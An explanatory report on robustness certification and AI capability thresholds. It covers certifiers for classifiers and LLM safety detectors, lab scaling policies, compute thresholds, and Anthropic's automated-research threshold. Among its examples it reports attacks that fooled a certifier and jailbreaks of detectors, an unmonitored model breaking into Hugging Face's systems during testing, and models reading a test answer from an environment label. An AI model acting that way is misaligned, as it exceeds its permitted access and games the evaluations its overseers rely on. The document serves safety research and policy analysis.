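- The certifier approved any output in which all classes had equal scores, at every radius. Such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes, so its true radius is zero.
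- Rounding could reduce the estimated constant of a network with extremely small weights to zero, which makes every radius look safe.

To test the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, with no special robustness, to 98.45% accuracy. They rescaled the weights of two layers in a way that left the network's behaviour essentially the same. The certifier then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

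They then wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language in which a computer checks a proof that the program meets its specification. The certifier computes with exact fractions and estimates the constants with a method that approaches the true value from above, whereas the old method approaches it from below and can stop too early. Computing the constants for CIFAR-10 took 19 hours, but this only has to be done once per network. Each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds.

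The two certifiers gave nearly the same results on networks trained for robustness in the normal way. The old one certified 95.76% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, and the new one certified 95.74%. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 0.3 percentage points. A developer who compared them only on such networks would have concluded that the old certifier was reliable. The flaws matter when someone else supplies the network and has a reason to make it look robust, which is also when people most need a certificate.

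Even the new certifier's proof does not cover rounding in the deployed network. The proof also assumes a few standard mathematical facts and applies only to a simple type of network.

### Certified radii and successful attacks

A certified radius can also be much smaller than the true radius, which is the distance to the nearest image that the model classifies differently. The certified radius is a lower bound on the true radius, and the size of the smallest successful attack found so far is an upper bound. If the two bounds are far apart, the certified radius may be too small, the attack may be larger than necessary, or both.

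Zhang and Frank measured this gap for a network that predicts how far someone has rotated a handwritten digit. Their certificates guarantee that the average prediction under noise shifts by at most 10 degrees. For 100 digits, they compared the certified radius with the smallest change that an attack needed to shift the prediction by more than 10 degrees. They left out 18 digits for which the attack failed within its search limit of 5. For the other 82, the certified radius averaged 0.146 and the smallest successful change averaged 0.504. The ratio of that change to the certified radius averaged 3.41, with a median of 3.48.

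The ratio of 3.4 is the product of two factors: how far the certificate falls short of the true radius and how far the attack overshoots it. It therefore does not show that certificates understate the true radius by a factor of 3.4. If both factors contributed equally, each would be about 1.8. A better attack would reduce the ratio without any change to the certificates.

Leaving out 18 digits has the opposite effect. If their certified radii were also about 0.146, their ratios would be at least 34, and the average over all 100 digits would be at least 9. The median would change much less. But a change of 5 is ten times the average change in a successful attack, so the search may have failed on some of these digits.

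The gap limits what we can conclude from a failed check. Suppose a digit has a certified radius of 0.15, its smallest known attack has size 0.5, and attackers can make changes of up to 0.3. The check fails because the certificate does not reach 0.3. The failure is a false alarm if the true radius is 0.4 and a correct warning if it is 0.2, but we cannot tell which from the certified radius and the known attack. For a small network, a complete verifier can settle the question, apart from rounding errors.

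For two of the 82 digits, the certified radius gave false assurance: the attack succeeded inside it, in one case at 39% of the radius. Zhang and Frank attribute these failures to sampling error, because their method estimates the variance and slope of the predictions from a limited number of noisy copies. They had expected errors in up to 5% of cases. Their confidence limits are also approximations that become exact only as the number of copies grows, unlike the limits that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter use for classifiers.

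The gap can be much smaller when developers train a network for the certifier. Tobler and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with several standard methods, and the share of images that survived every attack was 1.72 percentage points above the share that the certifier approved, so at most 1.72% of the test images can be false alarms at that radius. This figure is not directly comparable with the ratio of 3.4, because it is a share of images at one fixed radius and the ratio compares distances.

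For some classifiers, the certified radius equals the true radius. Brau and colleagues note that a linear classifier is easy to certify exactly, although its radii may be tiny. They also describe signed distance classifiers, whose score is designed to equal the distance to the boundary between two classes.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after a failed check. If a company ignored every answer without a certificate, it would lose about a fifth of the correct answers from the smoothed ImageNet classifier with 64% certified accuracy at radius 1, even if nobody attacked the classifier.

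### Counting changed tokens

Language models read text as discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers therefore often measure the distance between two prompts by the number of tokens that differ. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, use this distance to certify safety detectors, which decide whether a prompt is harmful before a model answers it. They adapt randomized smoothing by replacing random tokens with other tokens or with a blank, and measure how often the detector still recognises the noisy prompt as harmful.

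As with images, the certificate has to allow for the worst detector consistent with the observed votes. That detector labels as "harmful" the noisy texts that are likely to arise from the original prompt but unlikely to arise from the attacker's version. Finding these texts is a knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited space with the items that give the best value for their size.

The researchers certified a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The average radius was 2.02 tokens. They report 6.41 tokens for a detector based on the smaller Llama-3-8B, but only for an attacker who leaves the request unchanged and replaces tokens in a padded area after it.

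A calculation for the version with blanks shows why the radii are so small. Suppose the noise blanks out each token with probability 0.75, and the attacker changes two tokens. With probability 0.75² = 0.56, the noise blanks out both, and the detector receives the same text as it would have without the attack. A detector that always recognised the original as harmful would therefore still do so more than half the time. With three changed tokens the figure is 0.42, which is not enough for a majority vote. Blanking out 90% of the tokens would raise the limit to six changed tokens, but the detector would have to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens.

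Attacks give an upper bound on robustness here too. Chen and colleagues tested three language models on 50 harmful requests, using a strong attack with full access to the model and its defences. The models still refused 62% to 88% of the requests when the defences were randomised, but at most 2% when they were not. The researchers think the higher figures are misleading, because randomness makes successful prompts harder for the attack to find but does not rule them out.

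Excessive invariance is also a problem for text. Chen and colleagues point out that the 20 tokens the attack could add are enough to ask the model to refuse and explain why the original request is dangerous. The new prompt is arguably harmless, so a detector certified to call it harmful would be wrong.

The larger difficulty is that someone who wants dangerous instructions can word the request in any way. An attacker who alters an image often starts from a particular picture, such as a photograph of a road sign, and wants to stay close to it, but misuse of a language model has no such starting point. A radius of two tokens around each AdvBench request covers nearly identical requests, but not a paraphrase, a translation or a story with the request hidden inside it. The certificate also applies only to the detector's verdict, and does not limit what the model writes if the detector lets a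 prompt through.

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, measures distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model turns tokens into. The certificates cover small changes to these numbers. The classifier reads the embeddings one at a time and updates an internal state, which it multiplies by a matrix A at each step. If each step shrinks the existing uncertainty about the state to at most 90% of its size and adds one unit of new uncertainty, the total never exceeds ten units, however long the text is. Without the shrinking, the total would grow with every token.

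Thapliyal therefore trained the classifier to keep the largest row sum of A, ignoring signs, below 1. On a set of toxic comments, this raised the share of certified examples from 41% to 59%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Thapliyal calls it the exact boundary between classifiers that can and cannot be certified. Suppose the state is two numbers. Each step sets the first to twice the old value of the second, and the second depends only on the latest token. The largest row sum is 2, but the uncertainty never builds up because the state depends only on the last two tokens.

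These certificates apply to embeddings, but attackers choose tokens. A small region around one embedding may contain no other token, in which case the certificate covers no actual edit. Thapliyal notes that translating the radius into edits requires a separate calibration. The proof covers only the simple classifier for toxic comments. Thapliyal's detector for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) has a more complex design, and its results come from tests rather than a proof.

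### Limiting a model to its topic

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a certificate that limits the probability of an off-topic answer for every possible prompt, without using distances between prompts. Its example is a company that deploys a chatbot for one subject, such as health, and doesn't want users to make it help with tax fraud.

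The method uses two models. A large general model L reads the prompt and proposes an answer. A small guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted subject, calculates how likely that answer is as a piece of text in its field. The guide never sees the prompt, so no prompt can manipulate it. The system accepts the answer y only if

L(y | prompt) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k sets how strict the comparison is. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer.

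The guarantee follows directly. On each try, the probability of producing y is L(y | prompt) if y passes the comparison and zero if it does not. Either way, it is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). With T tries, the probability is at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

Suppose k is 2, so that L may assign each token up to four times the probability that G assigns it, on average. An on-topic answer with per-token probabilities of 0.1 under L and 0.05 under G passes, while an off-topic answer with 0.1 under L and 0.01 under G fails. An attacker could look for a prompt that makes L less likely to give the off-topic answer, so that it passes. But L would then have to assign it no more than 0.04 per token on average, so the chance of L producing a ten-token answer of this kind is at most 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, per try.

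This limit applies to one exact answer, and there are vastly many off-topic answers. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list them all or add up their limits one by one. For answers of N tokens, the sum can still be written as T × 2^(kN) times the probability that the guide would produce an off-topic text of that length. But with k = 2 and N = 100, the factor 2^(kN) is about 10⁶⁰, so the sum is useful only if the guide goes off-topic less than once in 10⁶⁰ texts, which no amount of testing could establish.

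Emde and colleagues instead take a finite collection of off-topic answers and report the highest probability limit for any one of them. In their example, a system handles ten requests per second and is allowed to produce an answer from this collection once a year, and they suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹. At about 315 million requests a year, any one listed answer would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. But if the collection contains 1,000 answers, each with a limit of 10⁻⁹, the guarantee allows an average of up to 315 such answers a year. The limits are worst cases, so the true number may be far lower, but the certificate does not prove that.

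An answer can also be on topic but unsafe, as when a health chatbot recommends a fatal dose. The guide does not receive the prompt, so it cannot be used to check whether an answer suits the question. "Yes, you can take these together" is an ordinary sentence in medical text, but whether it is dangerous depends on which medicines the user asked about.

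## Thresholds on what a model can do

The certificates for language models don't limit the harm that people can do with the answers, so developers of large models often argue that their models are too weak to be dangerous. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, nobody has to check every prompt and answer for that danger. A capability threshold marks the level of capability at which this argument no longer holds.

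### From tolerable risk to a test score

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, and a compute threshold concerns how much computation went into training it.

Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, a threshold might limit how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions about AI in theory, but too unreliable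 in practice because nobody can estimate these risks well.

They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which requires a model of how the harm would come about. Suppose a society tolerates one additional successful attack per 1,000 years, 20 people a year try to use an AI model for an attack, and safeguards stop 90% of them. Two people a year then get the model's help, which may raise each one's chance of success by at most

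0.001 / 2 = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percentage points. If the safeguards stop 99%, the limit rises to 0.5 percentage points. So the same ability may or may not be tolerable, depending on the number of attackers and the quality of the safeguards.

Because no test can measure such a small change in the chance of a successful attack, testers give the model questions or tasks that they think an attacker would struggle with, and compare its score with a threshold set in advance. A threshold on training compute is even easier to check, because the developer knows the amount without running any test.

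| Substitution | What becomes easier | What people assume |
|---|---|---|
| Capability for risk | Testers can study the model without forecasting attacks | How many attackers there are, how skilled they are, what safeguards stop, and how hard materials are to get |
| Test score for capability | Testers get a number they can compare across models | The test covers the attacker's real difficulties, and attackers can't get much more out of the model than testers |
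| Compute for test score | Developers know the figure before training ends | More computation means more ability, and methods stay about equally efficient |

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds would make companies less likely to decide what is acceptable after seeing the results, and would help them allocate safety resources consistently. But a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. For now, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and treat risk estimates as one consideration among several.

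OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) specifies the severity of harm for a risk threshold, but not the acceptable probability. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

### Help for people with basic training

The most developed capability threshold concerns chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's from its April 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

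| Company | Who gets help | What the help achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | It significantly helps them make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI ("High") | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | It enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
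| Google DeepMind ("CBRN uplift 1") | Actors with low to medium resources | It adds expected harm on a severe scale in reference scenarios |

A model that helps people grow a pathogen but not spread it could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's, which requires help with both. Google DeepMind's wording is closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. This makes its threshold more relevant to the safety property it stands in for, but harder to test.

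OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools that were available in 2021. A new model can therefore cross the threshold even if it adds nothing to what rival models already offer. If the baseline were updated as new models came out, each model might add only a little to the last, and none would ever cross the threshold.

All three leave the amount of help vague. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's wording could mean enabling one in 10,000 novices or all of them.

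The threshold also assumes that barriers outside the model will stay in place. OpenAI has written that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. If that barrier weakened, the same model would become more dangerous without its test scores changing.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a further threshold for new kinds of weapons. Anthropic's covers a model that a well-funded team could use in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to make something with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can itself carry out every step of making a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment.

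### The tests behind a rating

To decide whether a model has reached High, OpenAI runs four tests of laboratory knowledge. It reasons that a novice's main difficulty would be practical work, especially finding out why an experiment failed and learning what experienced scientists know but rarely write down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
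|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The threshold in the third test is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question. The other thresholds are roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores on each test. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because it trains the model to decline some dangerous questions, and a refusal may hide knowledge that an attacker could extract.

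This adjustment changes the result only in the third test. Astra declined 16 of the 60 questions and answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%. To reach the line of 48, it would have needed to know the answers to only 10 of the 16 it declined. The adjusted 90% may be too high, but it is plausible that Astra could beat the line.

Counting refusals as correct makes the score an upper bound only with respect to refusals. OpenAI also calls its results a lower bound on the model's abilities, because attackers might find better prompts, train the model further or connect it to better tools. The model's true ability could therefore be above or below the adjusted score.

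Astra beat three of the four lines, and OpenAI treated it as High to be cautious. OpenAI may retire two of the three tests because they might be too easy to show differences between current models. A more basic problem is that the tests compare the model with experts, whereas the threshold concerns what novices can do with its help. A novice has to notice that something went wrong, describe it and carry out the advice by hand. Question sets don't test these steps, so OpenAI also looks to laboratory trials with novices.

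For the Critical level, OpenAI uses four tests of skills related to biological design, such as predicting how well an altered virus shell packages genetic material. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, with 0.528 on the virus-shell test against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI describes most of these thresholds as difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A slightly lower threshold could have changed the virus-shell result, but Astra was much further below the thresholds on the other three tests.

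Test scores can also be too high. In an older test, a model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. A label in the computer environment included the words "single_true", and some versions of the model worked out from it that only one protein would bind. OpenAI has retired that test.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it again rated High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The safeguards for such a model need their own checks. SecureBio, which supplied the virology questions, tested the model before release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability. But when testers switched off the separate filters around an early version, the model itself rarely refused to help with evading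 biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with all safeguards active had refused throughout, so testing only the complete system would have missed the failure in the model itself.

### Early warnings and safety buffers

Models improve between tests, so developers need a warning before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's original 2023 policy used a safety buffer measured in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Anthropic tested again after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed to set its warning level at one-sixth of the threshold. A model just under the warning level could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be at only about two-thirds of the threshold.

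The calculation works only if people know how much more effective compute a model would need to gain a dangerous ability. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine the buffer's size. The company replaced it with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's abilities.

Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which are test results meant to show that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. Its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached the alert threshold for chemical and biological weapons in August 2025. OpenAI calls its equivalents, listed in the table above, "indicative thresholds". If a model crosses them, a group of company leaders can recommend safeguards or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study.

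A buffer reduces false assurance but causes more false alarms, as in Hubinger's scheme for deceptive models. It must cover gains made after release as well as during training. Users may find better prompts and build better tools, so a model's usable ability can grow while its parameters stay the same.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which increases computation by about 20%. OpenAI knows its models have passed this threshold, so the decision to monitor no longer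 depends on predicting how dangerous each new model will be.

### How Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. For all its earlier models, Anthropic had clearly ruled out that they could significantly help people with basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could not clearly rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could provide such help. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time with ASL-2 safeguards.

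Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required the company to act as if a model might have crossed a threshold unless there was an affirmative case that the model was sufficiently far from it. Activating stricter safeguards for Opus 4 may therefore have been unnecessary, and it is not evidence that the model was dangerous. But the rule also protects against a model that has crossed the threshold when no one can prove it has. OpenAI reasoned the same way about its ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

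ASL-3 includes filters that block dangerous questions and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and stronger protection against theft of the model's parameters. These measures rest on assumptions about attackers. Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 security must protect against. It argued that the main danger was many people using the model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak that works for almost any request than from theft. If that is wrong, a company could meet every ASL-3 requirement and still have its model stolen by an employee.

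### From fixed levels to written arguments

In its early policies, Anthropic listed the safeguards that more capable future models would need and said it would pause if it could not put them in place in time. In February 2026, it replaced this system with version 3.0, which describes the arguments a developer should be able to make about future abilities. At the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model.

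Anthropic found lists of specific controls too rigid, because nobody could say in advance which ones would be adequate. It had already stopped relying on tests fixed beforehand, since they could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, adds that the company had an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Risk thresholds have the same problem, since a company gains from a low estimate.

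Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while less careful companies went ahead, those companies would take the lead and the world might become less safe. It therefore separated what it promises to do alone, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include security against well-resourced attackers, which it had previously presented as its own commitment.

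Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the threats it considered, the evidence, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. This lets it admit that a risk is high without automatically having to stop. Williams and Freund welcome the openness but note that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also worry that dropping the pause makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on.

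Written arguments can include evidence that the writers of a checklist did not foresee, but they are harder to check. An auditor can verify that a company has installed a particular filter, but people may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments. For now, its policy requires outside review only if its oversight trust requests it, or if a report both has major redactions and covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research.

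OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, similarly states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The company describes matching the rigor of safety arguments in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration.

### Training compute as a first filter

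Legislators need a rule that applies before anyone has tested a model, and they have chosen training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication). The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

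A common estimate of the number of operations is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later by a Chinese company, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Only Llama exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵. Yet in DeepSeek's comparison, DeepSeek-V3 answered 59% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, while Llama answered 51%.

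Llama is also an example of a false alarm, at least for one kind of harm. In Meta's trial, the model gave no significant help to people planning a chemical or biological attack. A model trained with a great deal of computation can still turn out not to be dangerous if its data are poor, its training methods are inefficient or its abilities are in other areas.

Compute thresholds miss some capable models because of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its stronger model R1. The smaller model solved 73% of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning instead. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10²⁰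 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. The Act's introductory text also counts the computation used to generate training data, but this is small compared with the amount used to train the stronger model.

Companies' own policies face the same problem. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model distilled from one that stayed below its High capability threshold, unless it has reason to believe the distilled model's capability has increased significantly. This exemption is sensible when the company knows the original model, but a legal threshold on compute doesn't show where a small model's abilities came from.

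Both errors can grow over time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 10²⁴ two years later, so the threshold misses the new model. OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning can also bring out new abilities with less training than earlier methods needed. Meanwhile, as computation gets cheaper, more developers cross the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional.

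Koessler and colleagues accept that compute is a very imperfect measure of risk, but defend it as an initial filter. It is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts, when no capability test is possible. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the usual result is extra testing and paperwork, not a ban. The rules mostly don't apply to small developers.

This defence is stronger against false alarms than against misses, because later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter flagged, but a dangerous model that it let through might never be tested. The AI Act partly addresses this. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold. In California,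 a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

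## The threshold for automated AI research at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic has a threshold for how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which is much harder to measure than the computation used in a training run. In 2026 the company revised the threshold's definition twice, reported in August that it was still below the threshold, and determined in November that it had met it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined the evidence during this period, including much that the public has not seen.

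The threshold is part of a broader one for automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic assesses only AI research for now. Models are probably strongest there, and their abilities are easier to assess. Faster AI research alone could also bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

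### What counts as doubling

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
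- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computation.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, computation grows 3-fold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the rate it grows about 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

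This is much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If researchers became twice as productive, they would make two years of algorithmic improvements in one. Efficiency would grow 9-fold, but computation would still grow only 3-fold, because it depends on chips and data centres. The total would be 27-fold, or one and a half years of normal progress. Reaching 81-fold with the same growth in computation would require three years of algorithmic improvements in one.

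### How the definition changed

Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024. A model crossed it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically accelerate the growth of effective scale. In March 2025, Anthropic split these abilities into two levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, described the acceleration as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made clear that Anthropic meant the pace of progress itself. The company called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

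The July revision addressed a different ambiguity, about whether AI crosses the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. Without AI tools, progress might have slowed to half its former pace because researchers had used up the easy ideas. If AI tools restored the former pace, they would have doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise be, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that such a case does not cross the threshold, because the slowdown could go on cancelling the help from AI. The company wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI at an ever faster pace, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

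### The February report

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in earlier research that it was hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when it summarised the results.

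METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which addressed full automation but not the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, before automating all of it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

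METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed. The conclusion was right, but a survey this weak might have given the same result for a more dangerous model.

### Just below two in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day, found noticeably less conviction behind the rating than before, because the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Models scored so close to the maximum that the tests no longer showed how much they were improving, so the assessment relied more on measurements of the pace of research.

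According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production software. The company judged that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

The amount of code is a poor guide to the pace of progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa is right about productivity, the policy requires a doubling of progress.

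METR also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less certain that it was below the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In the policy's example, effective scale grows 76-fold in a year at a factor of 1.97 and 81-fold at a factor of 2, a difference far too small for any available method to detect.

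In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that Anthropic conceded several objections in its risk report without changing its conclusions. Mowshowitz also noted that the company's oversight trust could have requested an outside review but had not.

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the company's "early warning threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

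### METR's estimate of the speed-up

On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining training compute, staffing data, staff surveys, and test results for released and unreleased models. The team also interviewed about 15 employees but did not try out the unreleased models itself.

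The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, it could use the date when most employees gained access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

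The result depends heavily on the analysis:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the team, using all the evidence | About 2 times |

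Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fit the data roughly equally well. The team also said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Benchmarks mainly measure tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, so the gains may not carry over to open-ended research.

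METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

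Progress can also accelerate because of a new method, whoever invents it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method may raise the pace only once, whereas the threshold concerns a self-reinforcing process.

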